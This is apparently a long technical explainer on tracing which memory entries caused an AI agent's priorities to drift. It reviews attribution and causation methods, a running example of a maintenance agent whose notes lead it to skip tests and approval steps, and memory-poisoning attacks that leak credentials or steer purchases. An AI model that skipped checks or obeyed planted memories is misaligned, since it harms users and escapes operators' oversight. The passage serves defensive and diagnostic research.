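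The gap between these two results can be substantial. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, studied a model trained to look up facts in a database instead of memorizing them. In 12,228 tests, they deleted facts and asked the model about them with retrieval on and off. With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases. With retrieval on, the rate was 0.7% for the original database and 13.6% for one that the researchers had stocked with entries leading to the same answer by other routes. The model could still get the answer from similar entries after the original was deleted. Each of these facts had one correct answer, whereas a preference for speed can leave traces in many differently worded notes, so the problem may well be worse for priorities.

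The operator also has to choose how much of the agent's behavior to score. Scoring the probability that the model assigns to one fixed piece of text takes the least compute, a single pass through the model. Scoring the next action is closer to what the operator cares about, but it misses delayed effects, which Xu and colleagues found to be common. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) scores whole runs instead. It resamples one step, lets the agent continue, and compares the distribution of final outcomes with the original one. This captures delayed effects, but every later step adds randomness, so the comparison needs more repetitions.

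Repetition is necessary even when the model's sampling temperature is zero, a setting that makes it always pick the most probable next token. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,124 requests twice at this setting, a day apart, and 82 of the scores changed. An investigator who ran the model with the full store on Monday and without C on Tuesday could mistake such changes for an effect of C. Alternating between the two versions several times in one session reduces this risk.

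### Estimating many effects from random removals

Removing entries one at a time takes a lot of computation when there are many. Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed ContextCite, which estimates the influence of every part of a context from a small number of random removals. They tested it in 2024 on small models that are now long out of date, but later work still uses it as a baseline.

ContextCite starts with a response that the model has already written. It splits the context into parts called sources, which are usually sentences but could equally be memory entries. It then makes multiple copies of the context, randomly keeping each source with a probability of one half. For each copy, it calculates the probability f(v) that the model would write the same response, where v is a list with a 1 for each source present and a 0 for each source missing. The model doesn't write anything new at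 this stage.

The method then fits a simple equation, called a surrogate because it stands in for the model:

log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The left side is the log odds of the response. The equation uses log odds instead of probability because a sum of weights can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Each weight w is the score of one source. For example, including a source with a weight of 2 multiplies the odds of the response by about 7.

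The surrogate is also sparse, because the fitting procedure penalizes weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify this by observing that only a handful of sentences usually matter for a given statement. Sparsity also saves computation. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98.

To check the scores, the researchers removed the highest-ranked sources and measured how far the probability of the response fell. With 32 removals, ContextCite consistently matched or beat rankings based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. The researchers also planted instructions in the context that hijacked the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

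That last result is weak evidence about a drifted priority, because a planted instruction is a single strong influence, the kind a sparse surrogate is good at finding. If twenty notes each push the maintenance agent slightly toward speed, the penalty may set many of their weights to zero. ContextCite also scores one exact response, and an agent can announce the same shortcut in many ways. An investigator could instead fit the equation to the share of speed choices on the probe set, but would then have to run all 100 dilemmas for every random copy of the store.

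### Learning to read attention weights

ContextCite has to repeat its computation for every new response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a method that avoids most of this work by using attention weights, which the model computes anyway. When a language model produces a token, these weights determine how much information it takes from each earlier token. The model has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights.

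Averaging the weights over all heads is an obvious way to estimate influence, but it works well for some models and badly for others. Heads do different jobs. When a model answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football game, one head concentrated on the distances of the field goals, while two others concentrated on seemingly unrelated text. The method, called AT2, therefore learns how far to rely on each head:

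score(i) = Σ θ_h · attention_h(i)

Here attention_h(i) is the attention from head h to source i while the model writes the response, and θ_h is the learned coefficient for that head. To find the coefficients, the researchers made 32 random removals in each of 2,000 training examples and adjusted θ until the scores predicted the measured effects.

Training takes about 64,000 passes through the model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one pass, compared with at least 32 passes for ContextCite. After about 2,000 responses, the total time including training is lower than ContextCite's. The scores were about as accurate as those from many fresh removals, and coefficients learned on general examples worked nearly as well as those learned on the task itself.

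AT2 needs access to the model's internal computations, which customers of a closed model usually don't have. It also predicts the effect of a removal without carrying it out. The researchers tested these predictions on single responses, mostly summaries and answers to questions. If an agent's priority has drifted, AT2 could narrow forty candidate entries to a shortlist, but the investigator would still have to test those entries on the probe set.

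### Tracing one decision through a session

An agent reads its memory alongside instructions, tool results and its own earlier steps, any of which might explain an action. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a customer service agent that immediately issues a refund when a user asks about a delayed shipment. The user may be delighted, and the record shows no error, so a tool that looks for failures finds nothing. The cause in this example is a memory that earlier refunds had received high scores. This memory closely resembles entry A, which records the user's pleasure at a skipped test.

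Their framework works in two stages. It first reveals the session to the model one component at a time, where a component is a message, a tool result, a retrieved memory or a step by the agent. After each component, it calculates how probable the agent's final action has become:

gain(i) = log p(action | components 1 to i) − log p(action | components 1 to i − 1)

Suppose the model assigns a refund a probability of 2% before it reads the memory and 40% afterward. The gain is log(0.40/0.02), or about 3.0. If a later message raises the probability from 40% to 44%, its gain is only about 0.1.

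The second stage scores each sentence within the components that had large gains. The score has two parts, called drop and hold. Drop is the fall in the log probability of the action when the sentence is removed. Hold compares the probability of the action given that sentence alone with its probability given the whole session up to that point. A sentence scores highly if the action depends on it and it can produce the action almost by itself.

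Qian and colleagues tested eight cases, including one of what they call value drift. An agent with instructions to be extremely frugal gives a family financial advice. The user ignores its advice, buys an expensive gaming laptop, and later reports that the laptop saved money and helped earn $800. When the user then asks about a $1,000 office chair, the agent recommends buying it. Their framework gave its highest component score to the user's report about the laptop, and its highest sentence score to the part about earning $800. No attacker is involved, and the agent favors a different goal than it did at the start. However, the researchers designed the scenario, and a single recommendation doesn't establish a lasting change.

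Across the eight cases, the framework ranked a correct sentence first 94% of the time, compared with 81% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. A sentence counted as correct if all five human annotators had marked it as a likely cause, so the test measures agreement with human readers, who would probably overlook an entry like C. The first stage also depends on the order of the session. If two entries carry the same message, the first gets most of the credit, because the action is already probable before the model reads the second.

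### Replaying the agent with one entry neutralized

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a memory by changing it and letting the agent continue to the end of its task. The method was built to catch planted or misleading memories, and the paper uses "memory drift" to mean the harm such a memory does to a task, rather than a lasting change in the agent's goals.

They begin with an example in which the suspicious entry is harmless. An agent that books flights retrieves five memories. One looks strange, is highly relevant to the task and attracts much of the model's attention, so a content-based filter would flag it. Another looks routine but supplies a payment address controlled by an attacker. The agent uses that address, leaks the user's credentials and reports a successful booking. The leak still happens if the strange memory is neutralized, but not if the routine one is.

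To measure the effect of a single memory, Pan and colleagues restore the agent to its recorded state just before an action and let it continue with its original memories. They then return to the same state, have a language model rewrite one memory to remove its suspected influence, and let the agent continue again. Both runs use the same model, tools, environment and random seed. The researchers keep the pair only if the rewrite removed the suspected influence and preserved the harmless content. If the agent retrieved four memories, each action requires one original run and four altered ones.

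They compare each pair of runs for four events:

- The agent's next action changes, because it picks another tool, gives the tool different arguments, or alters the order or target of its calls.
- An attack that succeeded in the original run fails in the altered one.
- A policy violation in the original run disappears.
- A task that failed in the original run succeeds.

They replay each comparison three times and record an event if it occurs in at least two of the replays. On one test set, the final detector's main accuracy score rose from 0.58 with one replay to 0.61 with three. Using five replays did not raise it further.

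The last three events count changes in one direction only. If neutralizing a memory turns a success into a failure, that change doesn't count as evidence against a finding of harm based on other pairs. This could be a problem for measuring priorities. Suppose the maintenance agent chooses speed in some dilemma 60% of the time, regardless of the content of an irrelevant entry. If the two runs vary independently, the agent will choose speed in the original run and reliability in the altered one in 24% of pairs. A majority vote over three pairs would then wrongly attribute the choice of speed to the irrelevant entry about 15% of the time. Subtracting the changes in the opposite direction would bring the average effect to zero.

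Replays are too slow to run before every action an agent takes, so Pan and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to predict their results. The input to this risk model includes the task, the session so far, the memory in question and the other retrieved memories, but not the agent's next action or anything after it. The model estimates the probability of each of the four events and uses the highest as the memory's risk. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the system neutralizes the memory before the agent reads it. This adds about 1.5 seconds per task, while direct replay takes roughly 20 times as long.

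The table shows how many of the harmful memories each detector found in three collections of memory-poisoning attacks when it was allowed to flag 10% of the harmless memories. The agent was GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5 received the same information as the risk model, plus a few worked examples.

| Test set | Share of memories that were harmful | Found by DriftGuard | Found by Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
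| MINJA | 6% | 67% | 53% |
| AgentPoison | 11% | 73% | 56% |
| MPBench | 4% | 55% | 40% |

DriftGuard is clearly better than a strong model that only reads the memories, but it is far from reliable at identifying the memory that caused a change. Out of 1,000 memories in MPBench, about 41 are harmful. DriftGuard would find 23 of them and wrongly flag 96 others, so only about one in five flagged memories would be a real cause. That may be acceptable for a defense, since rewriting a harmless memory often does little damage, but an investigator who wants to know why an agent changed needs more precision. As a defense against one type of attack, DriftGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 3% and raised the agent's success at its proper tasks from 12% to 56%.

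The predictions depended partly on the session so far. The main accuracy score on AgentPoison fell from 0.61 to 0.47 when the researchers withheld the session, and to 0.39 when they shuffled it. Whether a memory is harmful evidently depends on what the agent is doing when it reads the memory, which is another reason not to judge entries by their text alone.

Paired replay applies to priorities that shifted without an attacker, but the trained risk model probably doesn't. The maintenance agent has no attack to remove, it may not violate any written policy, and it usually completes its tasks. Neutralizing an entry is also easier when it contains a malicious instruction than when it says that the team values fast delivery. An investigator could keep the replays but instead count how often the agent's choice in a dilemma switches between speed and reliability. Pan and colleagues neutralize only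 one memory at a time, so they can't detect influences that arise from several memories together.

### How repeatable the effects are

Even a careful replay gives a result for one model, one session and one arrangement of the context. Yang and colleagues tested whether the effects of single memories survive when these conditions change. They used records of web pages that an agent had visited, and asked a model questions about them with and without one record:

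effect = score(question, filler and memory) − score(question, filler)

Both versions included the same four unrelated records as filler. Across 1,157 memory-question pairs, 85% of the effects were exactly zero. Memories that contained the answer raised the share of correct answers from 11.5% to 46%. Their average gain was 0.33 compared with their effect on similar questions they didn't answer, on a scale where 1 means every wrong answer becomes right.

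This average difference stayed positive, at 0.50 in a new session in which the researchers also varied the position of the memory, and 0.60 with a different model. Results for individual pairs of memory and question were less stable. The researchers labeled each memory as helping, hurting or making no difference to a question, and measured how well the labels agreed between conditions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.78 in a new session with the memory in the same position, 0.65 with the memory in a new position, and 0.58 between the two models.

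Adding any text at all causes some of this instability. When the researchers inserted memories chosen without regard to the question, 12% of the wrong answers became right and 15% of the right answers became wrong. A few of those memories may have been relevant, so these figures are upper limits on the effect of adding irrelevant text. They are still large enough that a single comparison is weak evidence that an entry caused a change.

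For the maintenance agent, this suggests that a claim about an average effect, such as C adding about 15 speed choices in 100, is more likely to replicate than a claim that C made the agent skip the tests in one dilemma. The investigator should also vary C's position in the context between runs. The study tested only the recall of facts in a single response. When Yang and colleagues applied the same method to two coding benchmarks, the memories had no measurable effect, so it remains unknown whether effects on an agent's priorities are repeatable.

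### When a changed action is not enough

Removing a memory entry may have a repeatable effect on what the agent does without changing which goal it serves. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) demonstrate this clearly in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, which studies a simulated robot that takes a block from a tray and must later return it to the same tray. All the candidate trays are empty by then, so the robot can identify the right one only from its memory of its earlier movements.

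The researchers created pairs of histories that ended in exactly the same situation but called for different trays. They gave the robot each memory in turn and kept everything else the same, including the random seed. Changing the memory changed the robot's movement in all 64 pairs. The robot headed for the correct tray 73% of the time, but it chose correctly with both memories and all three random seeds in only 20 pairs. In another task, swapping two blocks, the movement changed in all 24 pairs, but the choice of tray changed in none. A test that measured only whether the movement changed would have found an effect of memory in every pair in both tasks.

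Replacing the memory was more informative than erasing it because it showed that the memory's content directed the robot. When the researchers gave robots the history from an episode with a different target, all 48 continued toward that target, and none completed its own task. The same happened with a second robot system. Clearing the first robot's memory also made most attempts fail, but those failures show only that the robot needed its memory. The timing of the measurement also mattered, because after an early replacement the robot's next movements did not indicate which tray it would choose, even though every run later settled on the one in the substituted history.

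*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) supports similar caution for other robot systems. Replacing a stored fact with a different one had no clear effect beyond that of replacing it with the same fact, so some of the sensitivity seems to come from the replacement itself. In both studies, memory consists of recorded observations instead of written notes, and the tasks have a correct answer. The numbers therefore don't transfer to language agents, but the same mistake is easy to make when studying those agents. For example, DriftGuard's first event occurs whenever the agent calls a different tool or changes an argument. If the maintenance agent, without C, reads the log files in a different order but still skips the tests, its action has changed without a change in its priority.

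The investigator can adapt the robot test by running the probe set with three replacements for C: a reworded version with the same meaning, an unrelated rule of the same length, and an opposite rule requiring the agent to ask before every deployment. If the agent still makes about 60 speed choices with the reworded rule, about 45 with the unrelated one and fewer still with the opposite one, the content of C is guiding its choices. If the count also falls to 45 with the reworded rule, the 15-point difference depended on the exact wording of C or on the disturbance of replacing it, and the investigator does not yet have evidence that the meaning of C affected the choices.

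## When several entries share the influence

Entry C accounts for only 15 of the 50 speed choices that the maintenance agent gained. The other two suspects are A, the note that the user was pleased about a skipped test, and B, the reflection that the team values fast delivery. Removing either one alone leaves the score at 60, but removing both lowers it to 25, and removing C as well returns it to 10, the agent's starting level. An investigator who tested only one entry at a time would rule out A and B and look elsewhere for the other 35 choices.

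A and B are redundant, meaning either one alone can produce the full effect of the pair. Agents that write reflections are likely to create such pairs, since a reflection repeats the content of the notes it is based on. DriftGuard's one-at-a-time replays would miss these pairs.

### Redundant, joint and diffuse influence

Entries can also have an effect only in combination. Suppose one entry notes that the deployment script has an option to skip the approval step, and another notes that approvals have been slow this month. The first shows the agent a shortcut, and the second gives it a reason to take it. With both in memory, the agent makes 20 more speed choices, but either entry alone has no effect. *TracLLM* (2025), a method for finding the texts in a long context that contributed most to an output, has an example in which a model needs two texts, one comparing Alice with Bob and the other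 comparing Bob with Charlie, to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie.

Removing either entry in a joint pair eliminates the whole effect, so the operator has to delete only one of them to undo it. For the same reason, leave-one-out assigns 20 choices to each entry, for a total of 40, when the pair accounts for only 20.

A third possibility is diffuse influence. Suppose twenty entries each add 2.5 speed choices, regardless of which others are present. Leave-one-out then gives the right answer in principle, because the twenty effects add up to 50. But runs differ by about seven points by chance, so the investigator would need about thirty runs with an entry and thirty without it just to bring the margin of error down to the size of the effect. Doing this for all forty entries takes 123,000 dilemmas.

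A second test helps to tell these patterns apart. The investigator takes out all the suspects and puts them back one at a time.

| Pattern | Total effect | Effect of removing one entry | Effect of restoring one entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant pair (A and B) | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Joint pair | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Twenty small influences | 50 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Qian and colleagues' drop and hold scores combine the same two measurements for single sentences. These measurements can still miss an influential entry. If A and B could replace each other but worked only when C was present, both measurements would be zero for A and for B, and the investigator would have to test combinations.

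### Dividing the fifty extra choices

Behnam describes the Shapley value as the canonical answer to the question of what a participant contributes to a joint outcome. It comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a gain among the players. For a memory store, the investigator imagines adding the entries in every possible order, notes how much the score changes when each entry arrives, and takes the average:

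Shapley(i) = average over all orders of [S(entries before i, plus i) − S(entries before i)]

The calculation needs a score for every combination of the three suspects. The other 37 entries stay in the store throughout.

| Suspects in the store | Speed choices |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| C | 25 |
| A, or B, or both | 45 |
| C with A, or with B, or with both | 60 |

Three entries can be added in six orders. In the three orders where A comes before B, A raises the score by 35. In the other three, B has already had that effect and A adds nothing. A's Shapley value is therefore 17.5, and so is B's. C adds 15 whenever it is added, so its value is 15. The three values add up to 50, the whole difference between the full store and the store without the suspects. The leave-one-out effects are 0, 0 and 15, which leaves 35 choices unassigned.

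However, a Shapley value averages an entry's effect over stores that the agent may never have. A's value of 17.5 is the average of its effect without B (35) and its effect with B (0). An operator who deleted A from the current store, expecting 17 or 18 fewer speed choices, would see no change.

### What it means for an entry to be a cause

On the simplest account of causation, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Lawyers call this the but-for test. It fails in cases like that of A and B, which philosophers call overdetermination. For example, when several assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, the victim would have died even if any one of them had not fired. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), David Lewis, who developed the best-known theory of this kind, believed that such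 cases are unsuitable for testing a theory because we have no clear judgments about them. If Lewis was right, no method will reveal which of A and B was responsible.

The but-for test also fails in cases of preemption. One assassin fires, and a second, who was ready to shoot, sees this and holds back. The victim would have died either way, but only the first assassin caused the death. Something similar can happen in a memory store if retrieval returns entry A and would have returned entry B only if A were missing. Deleting A doesn't change the agent's choice because retrieval then returns B, even though B played no part in the original choice.

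Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, handle both kinds of case by asking whether the outcome would depend on the suspected cause under some imagined change to other facts. They exclude changes that interfere with the process actually at work. If A and B were both in the context, A counts as a cause because removing it when B is absent lowers the score from 60 to 25, and B counts for the same reason. If retrieval delivered only A, B does not count.

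These verdicts depend on the investigator's choice of model, that is, which facts to represent and how those facts affect one another. Redundancy and preemption look identical in a model that records only what was in the store, but they differ once the model also records which entries reached the context. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this dependence on a model an advantage, because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model describes the situation better.

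*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a later version of the definition that is stricter about contingencies. The investigator may hold other facts at their actual values but not change them. In the preemption case, B was never in the context, so the investigator removes A and stops retrieval from adding B in its place. Under this definition, a redundant pair is a cause and each member is only part of one, while each member of a joint pair is a cause in its own right. An operator can use this distinction to decide whether a repair requires deleting both entries or just one.

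### Degrees of responsibility

Under all these definitions, an entry either is a cause or is not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a scale:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

Here N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the suspected cause. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so N is 0 and each of the six voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so N is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

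To use this scale, the investigator must define an event that either happened or did not, such as the agent choosing speed in more than half of the dilemmas. Removing C alone lowers the score to 45 and prevents the event, so C has a degree of 1. Removing A prevents it only if B is already gone, so A has a degree of 1/2, and so does B.

| Entry | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
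|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 17.5 | 1/2 |
| B | 0 | 17.5 | 1/2 |
| C | 15 | 15 | 1 |

The Shapley value ranks C last because A and B each contributed more to the 50 extra choices. The degree of responsibility ranks C first because it is the only entry whose deletion alone would stop the agent from choosing speed most of the time. Both rankings are correct, but they answer different questions, so a report that names "the responsible entry" has to state which question it answers.

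The choice of threshold also affects which entries count as causes. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river and kill the fish. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If 80 kilograms are enough, only the larger polluter is a cause under the stricter definition, and if 50 are enough, the cause is the two companies together. In the maintenance agent's case, changing the event to "more than 30 speed choices" leaves A and B with a degree of 1/2 but drops C to 0, because the event occurs whenever A or B is present and never otherwise. For "more than 20," any one of the three entries is sufficient, so each has a degree of 1/3. An investigator should therefore fix the threshold before seeing the results, or use Shapley values, which don't require one.

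Noise makes a strict threshold even more delicate, since a measured score of 45 could easily come from a true score above 50. Chockler and Halpern define blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what someone knew before acting. An investigator can handle noise similarly, by averaging an entry's degree of responsibility over the possible true scores. If there is an 85% chance that the true score without C is 50 or lower, C's expected responsibility is 0.85, because its degree is 1 in those cases and 0 in the rest.

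Because the scale counts only the smallest set of changes, it also ignores how many different contingencies a cause has, as *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out. Suppose the agent favors speed whenever at least ten of eleven similar notes are present. Each note becomes decisive if any one of the other ten is missing, yet its degree of responsibility is 1/2, the same as that of A, which becomes decisive only if B is missing.

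Engineers can use the same scale to measure how well a system tolerates faults. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a requirement that any one of three system states satisfies on its own. Each state has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, and the system survives the failure of any two. A preference for speed that rests on many redundant notes is robust in the same way, so deleting a few of them probably won't change the agent.

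### Finding redundant entries with MeClear

To find harmful memories that single removals miss, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, calculate Shapley values for the memories that an agent has retrieved. Their theorem on redundant harm describes the situation of A and B in general terms. Suppose memories i and j can replace each other, and the value of the agent's answer falls by Δ if either or both are in the context:

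v(S) = u(S without i and j) − Δ, if S contains i or j

Here S is a set of memories, and u is the value that the other memories produce. When i and j are both present, removing only one leaves the loss of Δ in place, so both leave-one-out effects are zero. If memories are added in a random order, i and j are equally likely to come first, and whichever does causes the whole loss, so each has a Shapley value of −Δ/2. With r interchangeable memories, each has a Shapley value of −Δ/r. If we count speed choices as the loss, A and B fit the theorem with Δ = 35 and r = 2.

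The theorem also implies a weakness, because each memory's value shrinks as the group grows. MeClear treats a memory as harmful only if its Shapley value is below −0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If any one of seven notes could cause a loss of 35 points, or 0.35 on this scale, each would receive −0.05 and none would fall below the threshold, although together they would account for most of the agent's drift.

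The method first fixes the set of retrieved memories so that a deleted memory can't be replaced by another. It then estimates Shapley values, ranks the harmful memories and removes them cumulatively, starting with the worst. After each removal, it checks whether the agent gives the right answer. It keeps the smallest removal that achieved the largest verified gain. For the maintenance agent, removing A would leave the score at 60, also removing B would lower it to 25, and removing C as well would lower it to 10. A procedure that stopped at the first removal without a benefit would end after A, before the score dropped.

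One of the paper's examples is a question about which month someone called John was in Italy. The correct answer is December 2023, but the researchers planted two paraphrases of a memory that placed the trip in January. The answer's score was 1 without the planted memories and 0.5 with either or both. Leave-one-out flagged neither paraphrase. MeClear gave them values of −0.094 and −0.219, removed both and restored the correct answer. Interchangeable memories should have equal values, so the gap means either that the wording mattered or that the estimates are rough.

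MeClear's estimates are likely to be rough because it samples only 16 random orders. With 16 orders and five memories, the paper's error formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that every estimate is within about 0.81 of the exact value, which is almost no guarantee when the largest possible value is 1. The evidence that 16 orders are enough comes from the experiments, in which raising the number from 4 to 16 increased the share of planted errors found from 68% to 86%.

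Those experiments used 745 cases built from ten long conversations, with Kimi-k2.6 as the agent. The researchers planted one error in 375 cases, a redundant pair in 285, and a joint pair in 85. An error counted as found if the method ranked it among the top one or two suspects, depending on how many errors were planted. MeClear found 85.9% of the errors and restored the right answer in 82.3% of cases, although another passage of the paper gives the restoration rate as 80.5%. Leave-one-out found 38.3% of the errors and restored the right answer in 56.8% of cases.

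Nearly all of that gap comes from the redundant pairs, where leave-one-out restored the answer in only 6.3% of cases, compared with 68.4% for MeClear. For single errors, the two methods were close, at 87.2% and 89.6%. The overall figures imply that leave-one-out also restored the answer in roughly nine out of ten cases with joint pairs, about as often as MeClear, as expected when removing either entry is enough.

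ContextCite, which fits an equation to random removals, restored the answer in 81.5% of cases, slightly fewer than MeClear but within the margin of error. It probably did this well because it leaves out each memory half of the time, so it often tests one member of a redundant pair without the other. Shapley values are evidently not the only way to benefit from such tests. MeClear was also imprecise about when to stop removing memories. It identified exactly the planted set in 47% of cases and removed an average of 0.6 harmless memories per case.

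The theorem applies to drifted priorities without modification, since it makes no assumption about where the memories came from or what the score measures. The success rates carry over much less well, because every planted memory contained a factual error and the questions had correct answers that the method could check. The researchers also kept only the 1,178 of 7,986 candidate errors that clearly behaved as single, redundant or joint causes. In an ordinary memory store, an entry may be redundant with one entry and work jointly with another.

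### Identifying the kind of interaction

For any pair of entries, an investigator can measure how far the combined effect departs from the sum of the separate effects. With S as the set of entries already present, the interaction between i and j is

interaction = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

For A and B, starting without any suspects, this gives 45 − 45 − 45 + 10 = −35. The negative result means that the entries overlap, and its size is how much the investigator would double-count by adding their separate effects. For A and C, the result is 60 − 45 − 25 + 10 = 0, so their effects add up. For the joint pair about skipping approvals, the result would be +20. The signs are reversed in MeClear because its score measures success instead of harm.

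Yang and colleagues average this quantity over random orders but use it only for diagnosis, so it doesn't affect which memories MeClear removes. It is worth computing in an investigation once the list of suspect entries is short, since three entries form only three pairs while forty form 780. Pairwise values can't detect an effect that requires three entries at once.

### Harmful for one question, useful for another

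MeClear hides the harmful memories from the agent for a single query and leaves the store unchanged. Yang and colleagues argue that whether a memory is harmful depends on the query, the other memories in the context, the agent and the scoring method. A record that misleads the agent on one query may supply essential background for a later task, so one bad result doesn't justify deleting it permanently.

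This is sensible for Entry A, for example, because the note may encourage the agent to skip tests before a release but also records that the tests are slow, which is useful to someone planning to speed them up.

Still, hiding memories one query at a time is a poor remedy for a drifted priority. The agent would need a new analysis before every task, and MeClear confirms a repair by checking for a correct answer, but a dilemma between speed and reliability has no correct answer. An investigator can instead score the entries on the whole probe set, so that each score reflects an entry's effect in many situations. A harmful score then makes a stronger case for changing the store, provided the investigator also tests a second set of ordinary tasks to see what the agent would lose. These tests don't establish whether the repair would last.

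### When planted entries support one another

An investigator usually arrives after the damage has occurred and doesn't know which entries to suspect. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit for this situation and tests it on memory poisoning. The attacker never touches the memory store directly but leads the agent to save harmful entries during ordinary conversations. In a question-answering task, the entries teach the agent to shift the letter of its answer whenever a question contains the word "food." In a shopping task, they lead the agent to buy a particular brand's product when a customer wants a toothbrush.

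The audit gives each entry a replay score and an anomaly score. For the replay score, it replays every harmful episode without the entry and measures how much of the harm disappears, which is a leave-one-out effect. For the anomaly score, it compares the entry with others on similar subjects and adds up the contradictions, on the assumption that planted entries fit badly with related ones. It combines the scores with weights of 0.6 for replay and 0.4 for anomaly, then removes the highest-ranked entries. All the scoring happens before any deletion, so the order of the episodes can't affect the result.

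With GPT-4o on the question-answering task, the full audit cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 0%. Using only the replay score cut it to 32%, and using only the anomaly score cut it to 46%. Deleting the same number of entries at random left it at 74%. On the shopping task, the full audit cut the rate from 83% to 0%, and replay alone cut it to about 48%. The researchers reran retrieval after each removal in the shopping task, so another planted entry could replace the removed one and hide its effect. This redundancy probably partly explains why replay alone was weaker.

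The combination is sensitive to its weights. On GPT-4o question answering, the remaining attack success was 0% with a replay weight of 0.6, 34% with 0.4, and 29% with 0.8. An operator would have to find a good weight by trial, running a new round of deletions and tests for each attempt.

The method also fails abruptly when the share of planted entries rises. The table gives the attack success after the audit in the question-answering task.

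| Planted share of the store | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

In the shopping task, the break came between 15% and 24%. Tan and colleagues explain that removing one planted entry has little effect while others produce the same behavior, and that when there are enough planted entries, they are consistent with one another and no longer look anomalous. Beyond this point, the researchers suggest restoring an earlier version of the memory store or cleaning all of it.

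The exact position of the break is not very reliable. At 20% contamination, the remaining attack success rate for DeepSeek is 10% in the paper's main results but 0% in its contamination analysis. The analysis also lists the same pre-audit success rate at every contamination level, including for a store with no planted entries, where the attack could not have worked. GPT-4o's 60% at 25% contamination therefore can't be read as an improvement of only ten points. All three models are from 2024 and long out of date, and both tasks use the same attack.

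The audit could miss A, B and C even though they make up only 7.5% of the maintenance agent's store, well below the level at which the audit broke down. It relies on planted entries standing out, but the maintenance agent wrote these entries itself, in its usual style, and derived B from A, so the two agree. If the store drifts far enough, an old entry in favor of running every test will contradict most of its neighbors, and the anomaly score could flag it for deletion. The replay score is safer to use, as long as the investigator also removes entries in combination.

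### The cost of testing combinations

An exact Shapley calculation needs a score for every subset of the entries. Five retrieved memories have 32 subsets, which is manageable, but forty have 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, and each subset would need its own run of 100 dilemmas. Exact degrees of responsibility are also hard to compute in general. Chockler and Halpern prove that the problem belongs to a class with no known efficient method.

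Sampling reduces the computation needed, but by less when the investigator wants more certainty. By MeClear's formula, estimating forty Shapley values to within 5 points with 95% confidence could take about 5,900 random orders, each of which requires scoring the store forty times. Real stores should rarely need this many, because the formula assumes the worst case, but it covers only the error from sampling orders and ignores noise in the scores. *MemLens* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system that decides which memories to keep, uses a sampling budget of 20 to 100 for each memory, so the total grows in proportion to the number of memories. For forty entries, that means 800 to 4,000 versions of the store and 80,000 to 400,000 dilemmas.

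MemLens further reduces computation by measuring the values on a small model with 7 billion parameters instead of the agent's own model. This is risky for an investigation, since a memory's effect can change from one model to another. The values also measure answer quality, so an entry that makes the agent hasty could score well if it leads to quick and satisfactory replies.

When many entries share the influence, removing entries at random takes far fewer dilemmas than testing one entry at a time, because each random copy of the store provides information about all forty entries. If the twenty small effects of 2.5 points add up, an ordinary regression, without ContextCite's penalty on the weights, would need about 100 random copies and 10,000 dilemmas to estimate each effect as precisely as one-at-a-time testing does with 123,000.

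Another way to reduce the number of tests is to assign responsibility to groups of entries. If A and B form one group, C a second and the remaining 37 entries a third, there are only eight combinations to test. Removing one group at a time gives effects of 35, 15 and 0, which add up to the full 50 because the redundant entries, A and B, are now removed together. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies this idea to teams of AI agents. It gives each agent an identical clone, which makes leave-one-out fail because the clone can always take over. It then adds each agent's score to its clone's to get a score for their shared role.

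This works only if redundant entries are in the same group. If the investigator sorts entries by topic and puts A under testing and B under team preferences, removing either group alone leaves the score at 60. Sorting by origin is safer for entries like these. MemLens, for instance, keeps links from each summary to the records behind it, and an investigator could use such links to group B with A. Redundant entries that the agent wrote independently have no such link, so it is still worth testing the groups in combination. Six groups have 64 combinations, and running each once takes 6,400 dilemmas.

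A group score doesn't show which entries in the group matter. The investigator can split an influential group in half and test each half by removing it and by restoring it alone. If the group is {A, B}, removing either half changes nothing and restoring either half brings back all 35 choices, so the operator knows that both entries must be deleted or rewritten. With larger groups, ending the splitting early saves computation but means deleting or rewriting a larger number of harmless entries, including build commands that the agent needs.

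## Changes that appear only over many episodes

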